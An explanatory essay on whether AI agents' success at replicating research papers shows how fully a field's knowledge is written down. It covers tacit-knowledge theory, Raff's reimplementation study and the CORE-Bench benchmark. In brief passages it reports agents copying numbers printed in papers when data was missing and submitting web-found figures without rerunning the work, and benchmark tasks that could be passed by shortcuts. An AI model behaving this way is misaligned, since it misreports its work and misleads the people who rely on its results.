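# Replication of research papers by AI agents as a measure of how codified a field is

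## Written and unwritten knowledge in research, and the idea of testing for it with AI agents

Replication by AI agents means giving an AI system a published research paper and asking it to obtain the paper's results again. An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, running commands and writing code. It runs inside a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. Since 2024 several research groups have built benchmarks for replication, mostly to measure how good agents are at research. But the results may also be evidence about the papers. If an agent can reproduce a result from the published material without access to the authors, then perhaps that material was enough. Repeating this test over hundreds of papers might give a rough measure of how much of a field's knowledge is written down and how much is only in the heads of the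 people who work in it.

Codified knowledge is knowledge that people have recorded in papers, code or data, so that a competent outsider can use it without asking the authors. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that the work requires but the documents do not contain. The older literature often uses "tacit" in a stronger sense, to mean knowledge that nobody could write down, and switching between the two meanings causes a good deal of confusion.

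### Knowing more than one can tell

The idea goes back to Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. Bartholomaei (2005), in *To Know is to Be*, credits him with bringing it into social science and quotes his best-known statement of it, "we can know more than we can tell". Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, started from bodily skills. A cyclist knows how to stay upright but cannot say how, and may even have a wrong theory of it. Polanyi explained this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. The cyclist attends to the ride as a whole and relies on the many small muscular acts that make it up. Someone who turns full attention to those acts can no longer perform the skill.

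He thought intellectual skills had the same structure. A medical textbook lists the symptoms of a disease, but a student still has to learn to recognize them by seeing patients.

Polanyi argued that people can teach skills even though their instructions always leave a gap, because the pupil closes it by an intelligent effort of their own. A pupil who succeeds has discovered something that the teacher was unable to say. This complicates any attempt to test a document by giving it to a capable reader. If the reader gets the result, the success alone does not show how much the document contributed and how much the reader did.

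### The laser that nobody built from the journals

Polanyi argued mostly from everyday examples, while the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traces how physicists learned to build the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure. Earlier gas lasers had not worked above about half an atmosphere, because at higher pressures the electrical discharge tends to collapse into an arc instead of spreading evenly through the gas. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins called "Origin", had a TEA laser running in early 1968 but kept it secret until announcing it in 1970. The parts cost perhaps £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days.

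In the summer of 1971 Collins located seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at all of them, and later at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain. Nobody he spoke to had got a laser working from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned through contact with a laboratory that already had a working laser, by visits, telephone calls or the movement of staff. Four of the twelve transfers he mapped involved a person moving for a longer stay. Go-betweens did not help, and two respondents described failing to learn from someone who had all the particulars but had never built the device.

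This was partly because authors withheld information. The early articles served mainly to claim priority, and a member of Origin told Collins that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Laboratories saw each other as competitors, so a host might answer every question a visitor asked but volunteer nothing, which kept information from visitors who did not know what to ask.

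Some attempts to build the laser failed even though nobody was hiding anything, because the builders themselves did not know which of its features mattered. In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins gives the example of a large capacitor. A physicist who had visited a working laboratory would build a metal frame to hold it close to the top electrode. A physicist with only the circuit diagram, which shows how parts connect but not how far apart they sit, would naturally put such a heavy object on the bench. The connecting lead was then too long, so its inductance (roughly, its resistance to rapid changes in current) was too high and the laser did not work.

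Documents could also mislead by being too exact. For one model of laser, the source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One laboratory found this impossible. Another built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American group built one using lengths of aluminium banister rail.

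Collins left open the possibility that written sources could suffice. He allowed that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without reading anything, and noted that one British and one French laboratory had been no more than six months behind Origin on the more advanced design. He also conceded that he had picked a case that suited his argument. The field was new, so little of its craft had yet become part of a physicist's training, and it was experimental, so the craft was visible in the apparatus. Applying his result without adjustment to research done entirely on computers would be a mistake.

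Still, the small omissions he found turn up in ordinary papers. An essay on the blog Nintil describes what a newcomer would need to repeat a 2019 study of gene therapy in mice. The published study does not specify what the control animals ate beyond a "normal diet", which anaesthetic to use, or the temperatures and timings of a standard laboratory assay. The researchers could presumably supply each of these details by email.

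### Relational, somatic and collective

Omissions of that sort differ greatly from what Polanyi's cyclist leaves unsaid. In *Codes, Signs and the Explicit*, Collins distinguished knowledge that *is not* explicit from knowledge that *cannot be* made explicit, and complained that the whole discussion of tacit knowledge conflates the two. In his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, he replaced the single term with three.

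*Relational* tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could write down but have not, because of their relationships with one another. They may be keeping a secret, or they may not realise what the reader lacks. *Somatic* tacit knowledge resides in the body and brain. A physicist can write down the mechanics of balancing a bicycle, but no beginner can ride by consulting the equations. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and a person acquires it only by taking part in that community's life. The usual example is riding a bicycle in traffic, which depends on a feel for other road users' expectations, which differ between countries. Taber (2013), reviewing the book, explains that Collins located collective tacit knowledge in society and thought that machines lack it.

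Readers of Collins disagree about which of his categories the laser belongs in. Commoncog, a blog about expertise, discusses it as relational knowledge, along with a later case in which other laboratories could not repeat a Russian group's measurements on sapphire until one of the Russians came to work in Glasgow. Taber's summary of the book classes craft knowledge that spreads only through personal contact as collective. The relational reading seems better for the capacitor and the electrodes, because one sentence in an article would have solved either problem once somebody knew to write it.

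Relational knowledge is the kind that better documents could capture. In his sapphire paper, quoted in the Nintil essay, Collins proposed that experimenters report how hard the work was. He invented the example of a group that needed 17 months and about 165 runs to get its first result, and now needs about seven runs for each new sample. A reader with those numbers would at least know not to give up after the tenth failure.

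Somatic knowledge is mostly irrelevant to research done on a computer, and an agent working from a paper should most often lack relational knowledge. It is harder to predict how often agents will lack collective knowledge. If Collins was right about machines, they should have trouble wherever a method depends on a community's unspoken sense of which choices are sensible. But language models learn from enormous amounts of text written by such communities, and how much of that sense the text conveys is an open question.

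### Manuals that nobody opens

Some economists thought the idea of tacit knowledge was being overused. Cowan, David and Foray (2000) offered what they called a sceptical economist's guide to the subject in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*. Kimble, in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*, explains that their scheme separates knowledge that is already articulated, knowledge that nobody could articulate, and knowledge that people could articulate but apparently have not. The economists focused on the last kind and divided it by whether a "codebook" exists, meaning an agreed reference that lets people interpret what others in the field write.

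A group may have no codebook, or it may have one that its members learned so thoroughly that they rarely need to open it. Cowan and colleagues had in mind scientists working on a highly codified topic, who would consult the codebook only to settle a dispute or check a lapse of memory. A visitor to their laboratory sees them doing skilled work without consulting anything and concludes that the knowledge is tacit, even though it is written down. The economists suspected that many of the studies said to prove the importance of tacit knowledge contained this mistake.

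The criticism is weaker against the laser study than against studies based only on watching people work, because Collins also asked whether anyone had succeeded using only documents, and nobody had. It may still apply in part. One of the laser's developers told him that the crucial part was "the black art that goes into building radar transmitters". Perhaps some of that black art was in the radar engineering literature, where a laser physicist would not have thought to look. A reader who also knew that literature might have got further with the same articles, and a language model is much more like that reader than like a laser physicist of 1971.

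Whether knowledge counts as codified depends on who is reading. As Kimble summarises the economists' position, what is codified for one person can be tacit for a second and incomprehensible to a third. Collins, on the other side of the argument, reached much the same conclusion. In his working paper on codes, he imagines giving an integrated circuit to a computer engineer from before the semiconductor, who could learn nothing usable from it about how it works. He argued that engineers can learn how a device works by taking it apart only if they could very nearly have designed it themselves.

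Whether knowledge counts as codified therefore depends heavily on the ability of the "competent outsider" in the definition. If the outsider is an AI agent, its competence rises with each new model, so a field could look better documented even if its documentation has not changed.

*Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?*, a 2002 reply, objected that the economists' scheme neglects the difference between knowing facts about the world and having a skill, and that a body of knowledge can rarely be codified without losing something. The objection seems right, and it is a reason to treat codification as a matter of degree. But it doesn't undermine the economists' account of why people codify knowledge, which treats codification as a decision about costs and benefits. In research, authors do the work of writing everything down, and most of the benefit goes to strangers.

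### Alignment agendas that have gone quiet

The question matters in practice for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. An alignment agenda is a line of research within that effort, with its own problems, methods and community, which can be as small as a handful of people. If those people lose their funding or take other jobs, the agenda may go dormant even if nobody has shown that it was wrong.

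Someone who takes up an abandoned research agenda will have the papers, perhaps some code, and whatever the former members remember and are willing to explain. Once those members are out of reach, the newcomer can revive the agenda only as far as the documents allow. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that a technical skill can be lost when its practitioners leave without training successors, even if the written record survives. A funder who knew how well codified each agenda was could tell which ones could safely be left for a few years, and which would need someone to keep working on them or to write a great deal down first.

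### From a replicated result to a codified field

Collins's study already had most of the parts of a test for this. Its readers had documents, and the outcome was easy to check because the laser either operated or did not. But Collins could not make a physicist forget one attempt before starting another. An experimenter can more or less do this with an AI agent, by having it attempt a paper from the text alone and then, in a fresh session, with the authors' code or notes as well. The increase in success shows how much the added material helped and gives some indication of what the text lacked.

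What an agent's success shows depends on what the agent was given. Replication covers any route to the reported result, including a rerun, in which the agent executes the authors' code on their data, and a reimplementation, in which it writes the method anew from the paper's text. Code specifies hundreds of small choices that the text may never mention, such as how to clean the data or when to stop training a model. A successful rerun shows that the code and data were complete enough to produce the reported result, but the paper's text may still be underspecified, meaning that it leaves open a choice that changes the result. Similarly, a laboratory could have a TEA laser without having managed to build one. By the early 1970s two Canadian firms were manufacturing the device, and one British laboratory bought one after its own attempt at construction failed.

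The following steps, each with its own weak point, lead from agents' success at replicating papers to a conclusion about how codified the field is.

1. *An agent has a paper's text and no contact with its authors.* Contamination undermines this premise. If the agent's training data included the paper's code or results, the agent had more to go on than the text. The same is true if it can find the code online.
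2. *The agent obtains the reported result.* Somebody has to decide whether it did, and a grader may accept a number that the agent copied from the paper or reached by a shortcut.
3. *Therefore the text sufficed.* Polanyi's pupil is the difficulty here. A skilled agent may fill gaps in the text from its general knowledge of the field, and a persistent one may try settings until something matches, which is closer to Collins's reinvention than to following instructions.
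4. *Agents succeed on most papers in the field, therefore the field is codified.* The papers in a benchmark may be unrepresentative, for instance because its makers chose those with public data and cheap experiments. There is also more to a field than its results. Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, held that no rules can account for how a scientist finds a good idea for starting an inquiry, and an agent that repeats a finished experiment never has to find one.
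5. *Therefore a newcomer could resume the work from documents.* This is the conclusion that matters for alignment, and it inherits every weakness above it. Some agendas are also mainly theoretical and have few experimental results to replicate in the first place.

A failed replication is not reliable evidence of tacit knowledge either. The paper may be underspecified, but the agent may also have been too weak or run out of time, or the published result may have been wrong. One British group told Collins that it had built a laser that, as far as its members could see, exactly copied one that worked elsewhere. The copy did not work, and they gave up without finding out why.

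## One researcher's attempt to reimplement 255 machine-learning papers

Edward Raff, a machine-learning researcher at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, tried to reimplement 255 papers without looking at their authors' code. He succeeded with 162 of them, or 63.5%, as he reported in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019). People who build replication benchmarks for AI agents still cite this figure for comparison, for example in *RECLAIM* (2026).

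Raff's data came from notes he kept while writing a software library of machine-learning algorithms, before he planned to study replication. He took notes on the papers behind the library because, on an earlier project, he had struggled to find and understand the relevant paper again whenever he had to fix a bug. In his response to peer reviewers, which the machine-learning conference NeurIPS published, he guessed that the work had taken about 10,710 hours, or roughly 42 hours per paper.

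### What counted as a success

Each paper had to propose at least one new algorithm, and Raff had to have first tried to reimplement the paper between 2012 and 2017. The papers dated from 1984 to 2017. He dropped a paper if he had seen its source code before succeeding, or if he knew its authors well. In his conference slides, Raff stated the rule about code more strictly, disqualifying an attempt if he had looked at anyone's implementation. He could use standard libraries but had to write the method himself.

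He counted a paper as replicated if his own code confirmed at least 75% of its claims, with a tolerance that depended on the kind of claim. For example, a 300-fold speed-up was close enough to a reported 700-fold one. If the authors ranked their algorithm against others, at least 90% of its rankings had to match. As a last resort he accepted numbers within 10% of the published ones, and he judged results such as generated images by eye.

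These rules are fairly loose, but they suit the question of codification, because someone who gets the same speed-ups and rankings has probably built much the same method. A bigger problem is that Raff sometimes had more than the paper to work from. Many of his early attempts were at popular algorithms that others had already reimplemented many times, and he could consult lecture notes and similar material. He described these papers as a sizeable minority of the sample. Success on such a paper shows that someone, not necessarily the paper's authors, had written the method down.

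### Which papers he could replicate

Raff recorded 26 features of each paper and tested whether each was associated with success. Ten had a p-value of 0.05 or less, compared with about one expected by chance. The table gives his counts for six of those ten, and for the release of code, which had no significant association.

| Feature | Papers replicated, out of those attempted |
|---|---|
| Readings needed before he could implement the method | one: 45 of 45; two or three: 70 of 78 (90%); four or five: 33 of 57 (58%); six or more: 14 of 75 (19%) |
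| Emphasis | empirical: 66 of 80 (83%); balanced: 65 of 91 (71%); theoretical: 31 of 84 (37%) |
| Hyperparameters (settings that the researcher chooses) | given: 138 of 192 (72%); partly given: 3 of 8; not given: 21 of 55 (38%) |
| Pseudocode (an outline of the algorithm in the style of code) | very detailed: 14 of 17 (82%); none: 58 of 79 (73%); ordinary: 67 of 102 (66%); terse list of steps: 23 of 57 (40%) |
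| Length of the program | up to 500 lines: 82 of 103 (80%); 500 to 1,500: 50 of 88 (57%); longer: 30 of 64 (47%) |
| Computing power needed | graphics card: 24 of 29 (83%); desktop: 135 of 213 (63%); server: 3 of 3; cluster: 0 of 10 |
| Authors' code released | yes: 92 of 136 (68%); no: 70 of 119 (59%) |

The number of readings, which Raff called readability, had by far the strongest association (p ≈ 10⁻²⁴). It is also the hardest to interpret, because someone who cannot get a method to work will reread the paper, so the score partly reflects how the attempt went. Still, he replicated 115 of the 123 papers that he needed to read no more than three times. If false results had caused many of his failures, more of those clear papers should have failed too.

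The association with hyperparameters is more straightforward, since a reader without the settings must guess them. The pseudocode result surprised Raff, who had expected pseudocode to help. In *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, an essay for The Gradient, he explained that good prose can describe a process just as well, whereas a terse list of steps sends the reader back and forth between sections. Papers with more equations per page were less likely to be reproduced (p = 0.004), apparently because they were harder to read. Papers with more tables were more likely to be reproduced (p = 0.01), possibly because tables give the replicator exact numbers to aim for.

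Released code made little difference, which is unsurprising because Raff never looked at it. But the result suggests that authors who share their code do not write much more complete papers. In *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility*, Raff and Farris (2022) argued that releasing code can even make the text worse, because authors leave the details to the code. Their main example is word2vec, a widely used method for representing words as lists of numbers. Its paper and published code describe different procedures, and six years passed before anyone documented this publicly. During that time, nobody could have reimplemented word2vec correctly from the text, even though anyone could rerun the code.

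Raff did not record why individual attempts failed, but from memory he listed ambiguous notation, missing steps, equations whose derivatives he had to work out himself, and small unstated details that mattered a great deal. He rarely suspected that a result was false. Nearly everything on this list is relational tacit knowledge in Collins's sense, since the authors could have written it down.

Gundersen and Kjensmo (2018) had earlier put the reproducibility of AI research at only 26%. They checked what 400 papers documented and did not try to replicate any of them. Their sample differs from the 255 papers, so the comparison is rough, but a competent reader could probably repair many of the omissions they counted.

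### When the authors answered their email

Raff sent questions about 50 papers to their authors. At least one author replied about 26 of the papers, and he replicated 22 of those (85%). Nobody replied about the other 24, and he replicated one of those (4%).

Raff's 63.5% replication rate covers all 255 papers, including the 50 whose authors he contacted. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues, 2024) misreads it as the rate before he contacted them, and describes a rise from 63.5% to 84% afterward. Those 50 papers were harder to replicate than the others. He replicated 46% of them, compared with 68% of the other 205.

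If the replies supplied what the papers lacked, the difference of 80 percentage points is an early estimate of the gain from added material. The published text alone would then have been enough for fewer than 63.5% of the papers. Not counting the 22 successes whose authors helped, Raff reproduced 140 of the 255 papers, or 55%.

Authors who answer questions may also write better papers, so their replies may have done little to help with reimplementation. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, also suggested that authors who knew their results would hold up were more willing to help. They noted that large replication studies in psychology had found no similar benefit from involving the original authors.

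Better writing is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Raff often wrote to authors because something in their paper was missing or unclear, and a well-written paper would have given him less reason to ask. Yet he did better on the papers whose authors replied than on the papers he never asked about. For writing to explain the whole difference, a non-reply would also have to be a very reliable sign of a bad paper, but some of those authors were presumably just busy. Raff released anonymised data with *Quantifying Independently Reproducible ML* (Raff, 2019), so anyone could check this by comparing the 26 papers whose authors replied with the 24 whose authors didn't on readability, hyperparameters and the other features.

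Motivation is harder to rule out. Raff suggested that a reply may have encouraged him to keep going, and effort can matter a lot. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?*, a 2024 review, summarises an attempt by Collberg and Proebsting to run the code from 601 papers on computer systems. They succeeded with 32.3% of the papers when they had little time and 48.3% when they had plenty. Having the author available as well raised the figure only to 54.0%. Running existing code is much easier than reimplementing a paper, and the percentages cover all the papers rather than only the difficult ones, so we should expect a smaller gain from the authors' help.

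A cleaner test would not depend on who chooses to reply. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes a conference that came close to this. An AI agent checked the code behind 36 accepted papers, and authors had to resolve any problems before their papers could appear in the proceedings. Human reviewers approved 20 of the agent's queries, about ten papers, and closed all 20 after the authors responded. So authors can usually deal with a specific question when they have to. But these were reruns of existing code, some authors repaired their code instead of explaining it, and closing a query did not always mean that anyone had fully reproduced the result. PaperBench, a benchmark covered later, avoids the need for replies by giving agents the authors' clarifications at the start.

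The replies probably supplied missing details, and the true gain was probably large but below 80 points. This gain applies only to papers that Raff had already had trouble reimplementing.

### Days, months and years

A NeurIPS (2019) peer reviewer asked how long each replication had taken. Raff hadn't tracked this, but he reconstructed it for 90 of the 162 successes by comparing the date in his notes with the date he finished the code. *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (Raff, 2020) reports a median of 53.5 days and a mean of 218.8. The mean is much higher because some papers took years, the longest 4.5. These are calendar days, and he was often working on other things.

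Raff analysed the times with a Cox model, which medical researchers use to study how long patients survive, with replication taking the place of death. The model estimates how each feature multiplies the rate at which unreplicated papers are replicated, and it treats a failure as an attempt that has not succeeded so far. He did not know how long he had spent on the failures, so he assigned each one the mean of 218.8 days. Using the median gave similar results.

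Excellent readability multiplied the rate by about 4.5, and low readability multiplied it by about 0.27. Raff reimplemented papers without pseudocode faster. In a more flexible version of the model, he also reimplemented papers with released code faster, even though he had not looked at the code. He suspected that he worked harder when the authors seemed confident enough to publish their code, which lends some support to the idea that replies helped partly by encouraging him.

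A failed replication may mean only that the replicator stopped too soon, so any replication rate depends on how long the replicator keeps trying. If Raff had given up on every paper after two months, he would have missed nearly half of the successes he could date.

### What one reader can show

One advantage of using a single replicator is that differences in training between people can't explain why Raff succeeded with some papers and failed with others. His own skill could have grown over the six years, but the year of the attempt had no significant association with success (p = 0.67) or with speed. He found this reassuring, but it doesn't rule out an improvement in skill, because he also chose the papers. If he moved on to harder ones as he improved, the two effects would cancel out.

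The choice of papers matters more when comparing fields. Raff picked papers that interested him or seemed useful for his library, and his success varied widely by topic. He replicated 27 of 28 deep-learning papers, none of the six on Bayesian methods and none of the four on fairness. Raff rejected the conclusion that deep learning is almost completely codified and the other two topics are not codified at all. He was not an expert in every topic he tried, and he thought specialists might succeed where he had failed.

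Software tools may explain part of the deep-learning result. Modern libraries compute derivatives automatically, so a paper's failure to spell them out, one of the four problems on Raff's list, no longer prevents reimplementation. In the economists' terms, the library is part of the field's codebook, so a paper can omit a great deal and still be usable if everyone has the same library.

Raff regarded his overall rate as a lower bound on the share of papers that were reproducible. That is reasonable for reproducibility, but as a measure of codification the rate could be too high or too low. His unfamiliarity with some topics lowered it, while the lecture notes, the authors' replies and his own ability to fill gaps raised it. More replicators would help separate these influences, but human replication is slow. Raff calculated that 125 people working under the same conditions would spend a combined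 thousand years on the effort.

### Other human attempts

The later study by Gundersen and colleagues, mentioned above for its misreading of Raff, is the closest comparison. They took 30 highly cited AI papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016, set aside eight that needed data or hardware they could not get, and spent up to 40 hours on each of the rest. They did not contact authors, because they held that the documentation should contain everything necessary. They replicated half of the 22 papers at least in part. They did so for 86% of the papers that had shared code and data, and for 33% of those that had shared only data, where the team had to implement the method from the text.

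That 33% is about half of Raff's rate, even though it includes partial successes. The gap is more likely due to the time limit than to the choice of highly cited papers. Gundersen and colleagues listed lack of time as a reason for ten of the 15 papers without code, whereas Raff could return to a difficult paper for years. In *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* (Raff, 2022), Raff found that the papers he had replicated were cited more than the others, so a highly cited sample should if anything have a higher success rate.

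Other efforts are harder to compare. Volunteers signed up to reproduce 173 papers from NeurIPS 2019 in a challenge described by Pineau and colleagues, who declined to give an overall score because the findings did not suit such a coarse summary. In the 2022 edition of a similar challenge, volunteers had both code and data for 28 papers but could reproduce ten of them only partially, according to a hand count in an appendix to *CORE-Bench* (2024).

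## CORE-Bench: rerunning the authors' own code

Even with the authors' code and data, the 2022 volunteers could not always reproduce a paper in full. In September 2024, researchers at Princeton University published *CORE-Bench*, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can reproduce papers from their code and data.

### What the agent has to do

For each task, the agent gets a paper's code and data, along with one to eight questions about the results. It has to install the libraries the code depends on, work out which command to run, run it, and search the output for the answers. For example, it might have to report a neural network's test accuracy at a certain point in training, or a correlation shown in a plot of kitchen air quality. The agent solves the task only if it gets every question right.

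To make the answer key, the developers ran each paper's code three times. They accept an agent's answer if it falls within the range those three runs make plausible, and they never compare it with the number printed in the paper. If the code produces a different result from the one in the paper, an agent can solve the task without obtaining the published result.

The benchmark covers 90 papers from computer science, social science and medicine, with code in Python or R. The developers used half of them while building their own agents and kept the other 45 for testing. Each paper appears at three levels of difficulty:

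- *Easy*: the agent gets the complete output of a finished run and only has to find the answers in it.
- *Medium*: the agent gets a Dockerfile, which is a script that rebuilds the software environment the code needs, and instructions for using it.
- *Hard*: the agent gets the code, the data and a README file of instructions, but no Dockerfile.

All the papers come from Code Ocean, a website that hosts research code packaged with its data and software. The developers started from 5,090 packages and applied ten criteria. The code had to finish within 45 minutes, start with a fairly simple command, label its results clearly and give much the same results each time. One package they ran twice reported a probability of 0.42 and then 0.78. The code also had to work when the developers ran it on their own machines.

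### Complete files and vague papers

CORE-Bench tests a paper's released files. The agent never receives the paper's text, so it could score full marks even if the paper described its method in one vague paragraph.

In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) found that a paper's text adds little once an agent has the data and code. They built a similar benchmark from 54 social science papers and ran each agent with and without the paper. Claude Code, a scaffold made by the AI company Anthropic, solved 93.4% of the tasks without the paper and 94.5% with it. Ten tasks were impossible because data or code was missing. The agent always recognised this without the paper, but only 63% of the time with it, and otherwise tended to copy the printed numbers.

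CORE-Bench's developers left out every paper whose code they could not run, so the benchmark does not even test whether papers in general come with complete files. They disclosed this and saw no need to include irreproducible papers, since they wanted to measure agents. Alizadeh and colleagues likewise warned readers not to treat their scores as estimates of how reproducible social science is.

### From 21% to 100%

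The best agent of 2024 solved 21% of the test papers at the hard level. It ran OpenAI's GPT-4o in CORE-Agent, a scaffold that the developers had adapted to the benchmark. At the medium level the same agent solved 58%, so adding the Dockerfile raised its success rate by about 36 percentage points. Without one, agents often got stuck repeatedly trying to install the same library. When the developers raised the spending limit from $4 to $10 per task, success on the papers they used for development rose only from 26% to 31%.

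In December 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 78% of the hard tasks when it ran in Claude Code. The benchmark's developers then checked its failures by hand, gave credit for eight of them, and dropped one task because the code needed a dataset from a web address that no longer worked. This raised the score to 95%, and the developers declared the benchmark solved in a post titled *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

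*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, June 2026) re-examined the benchmark. On the paper's corrected version of the hard level, CORE-Bench v1.1, Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks and several other agents solved all but one. The benchmark was saturated, meaning that the best agents scored so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguished them.

The top score rose almost fivefold while the papers barely changed, so the score cannot be a property of the papers. The 95% score covers all but one of the original test papers, and 29 of the 39 tasks in v1.1 come from the original set. Someone who took the 2024 score as a measure of the papers would have concluded that nearly four-fifths of them came with inadequate files, although the developers had already run the code of every one. The 100% score doesn't describe the literature either, because the selection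 rule had ensured that practically every task was possible.

Scores also vary widely between agents of the same period. On the public leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, they range from about 4% to 78% on the same 45 papers.

The gain from added material also depends on the agent. The Dockerfile raised GPT-4o's score by 36 points, but it can add nothing for an agent that already solves every task without it. Later work uses a statistical model to correct for an agent's ability, in order to separate the agent's skill from the completeness of the material.

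Contamination might explain part of the rise, because the packages were public, but it is unlikely to explain most of it. In the social science benchmark, Claude Code did slightly better on papers published after its model's training data ended (96.2%) than on earlier ones (93.3%). When Alizadeh and colleagues asked it to identify the papers from anonymised files, it got the title, authors, journal and year all correct for only 11%.

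### Wrong answers in the key, and ways around the work

Nadgir and colleagues read records of the agents' runs, partly with the help of language models, and found errors in 15 of the 45 hard tasks. Seven tasks had grading errors, such as penalising an agent for reporting an unrounded number. Four were unsolvable, three had unclear or faulty questions, and one had an answer key that gave the lowest value on an axis when the question asked for the highest.

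They also found 20 tasks that an agent could solve without rerunning the analysis, so success on them isn't evidence that the released code works. One task was to give the label of the blue line in a plot, which an agent could guess because a common plotting library assigns colours in a fixed order. Another was to report a count that an agent could get by filtering the rows of a data file.

These problems had gone unnoticed because the agents of 2024 rarely got far enough to encounter them. An agent that can't install a library fails whether or not the answer key is right. As agents improve, flaws in the benchmark cause a growing share of the remaining failures, and the developers had to grade the last fifth of the tasks by hand.

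Some of the errors show why documentation matters. In one task, an agent using Python 3.12 and current libraries got a different answer from the one the authors' code gives under Python 3.6. A reader who doesn't know which version to use can follow every other instruction correctly and still get the wrong number. Because of the dead link, a package that was complete when the developers tested it in 2024 could not be rerun by the end of 2025. A successful rerun therefore shows only that the files are complete at the time of the test.

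### The same model in different scaffolds

Nadgir and colleagues ran each of three models in several scaffolds. The table shows the share of the 39 corrected tasks that each combination solved. Reasoning settings differed somewhat between runs, and one task is worth 2.6 percentage points, so small differences mean little.

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
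| The model company's own (Claude Code or Codex CLI) | 90% | 92% | 95% |
| OpenCode | 82% | 82% | 85% |
| CORE-Agent | 82% | 100% | 51% |

With GPT-5.4 at the same reasoning setting, OpenAI's Codex CLI scored about 44 points higher than CORE-Agent. But CORE-Agent got the only perfect score when it ran Claude Opus 4.6, so it is not simply a worse scaffold. Accuracy can also change between versions of the same scaffold. GPT-5.1 was about 40% more accurate in one version of Codex CLI than in a later one, where it gave up on tasks much sooner.

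GPT-5.4 failed 19 tasks in CORE-Agent but solved all of them in at least one other scaffold, so none of those failures shows that the files were incomplete. In one task, the links to the data pointed to a folder that did not exist. The agent searched the web for the paper's published results instead of repairing the links, and submitted a figure from the wrong experiment. In Codex CLI, GPT-5.4 ran the authors' code, which crashed because the folder's path was too long for the operating system. The model found the cause, changed one setting and finished the run.

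Much of the difference comes from how agents respond when the authors' code breaks. Agents that found the cause and made a targeted repair succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for those that abandoned the code and wrote their own. The rates were almost the same as these on the 26 papers where different agents had tried both approaches, so harder papers don't fully explain the gap. One agent that could not install a library rewrote an analysis of drug sensitivity, prepared the data differently from the authors and got the wrong value. By abandoning the authors' code, it lost whatever the code showed about how to prepare the data. Success rates fall on benchmarks that withhold code, which are covered later.

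### Physics, engineering and economics

Nadgir and colleagues assembled another 19 tasks to see whether agents could do as well in other disciplines. Ten came from engineering, five from physics, and two each from economics and computer science. Twelve configurations of Codex CLI solved between 84% and 100% of the tasks. Agents can evidently also rerun code in fields with different software and habits.

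These results don't show that physics is as well codified as medicine, because the set is tiny and its makers had again discarded tasks they found faulty. In 2024, agents did best on computer science. The developers suspected that the programming language was the reason, so the result may not mean that computer science is better documented. Computer science papers mostly used Python, while many of the others used R, whose packages can take much longer to install and whose output was often harder to read.

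### People working with and without an agent

Nadgir and colleagues also ran a randomised trial of how much agents help people. Five of the authors, all with master's degrees in data science, tried to rerun one result from each of 20 papers. Half the papers had won awards at machine-learning conferences and half came from the social sciences. In 25 sessions the person worked with GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI, and in the other 25 they could search the web but not use generative AI. Each session lasted at most three hours.

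Sessions without an agent lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with one. The true difference is probably larger, because five sessions without an agent hit the time limit and none with an agent did. In 19 of the 25 assisted sessions, the agent did all the work after a person started it. The effect on success was smaller, as participants matched the published result 18 times with an agent and 15 times without. They knew whether they had an agent and had an interest in the outcome, but it would have taken a very large bias to double the time.

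The agent helped mostly by setting up software and repairing code, where general technical knowledge can make up for poor documentation. On four papers, it fully handled missing or broken files when the person working alone could not. A successful rerun by a strong agent may therefore hide gaps that would stop a competent human.

Agents also overlooked instructions that did exist. One lost more than half an hour before trying the version of R that the README specified. Another ran the code on the wrong sample of data until the person told it to consult the paper, which supplied information the agent had not found in the files.

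### Papers that nobody had tested first

At least one attempt matched the published result for 18 of the trial's 20 papers. The trial did not require that anyone had already rerun a paper successfully, but it did require available code and data, a clear target and a short running time. Much larger studies with fewer such filters have found more problems. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) applied an automated workflow to 4,452 packages of code and data from five leading economics journals and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices. This check is far more demanding than CORE-Bench's handful of questions per paper, so the two rates are not comparable.

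An unsuccessful rerun does not always mean the files are faulty. In the conference audit by Dong and colleagues, 85 of the 133 checks were unsuccessful, but the agent judged that 68 of those gave no reason to ask the authors for anything. For example, authors may be unable to share private data, or may have said in advance that the full experiment takes too long to run.

*What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes how human teams tried to reproduce 64 articles from a leading psychology journal. The teams could fully reproduce 58% of the articles when they started from the authors' final dataset, but only 28% when they started from the raw data. They often had less trouble with the code for the final analysis than with working out how the authors had cleaned the data, which observations they had excluded and how they had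 constructed their variables.

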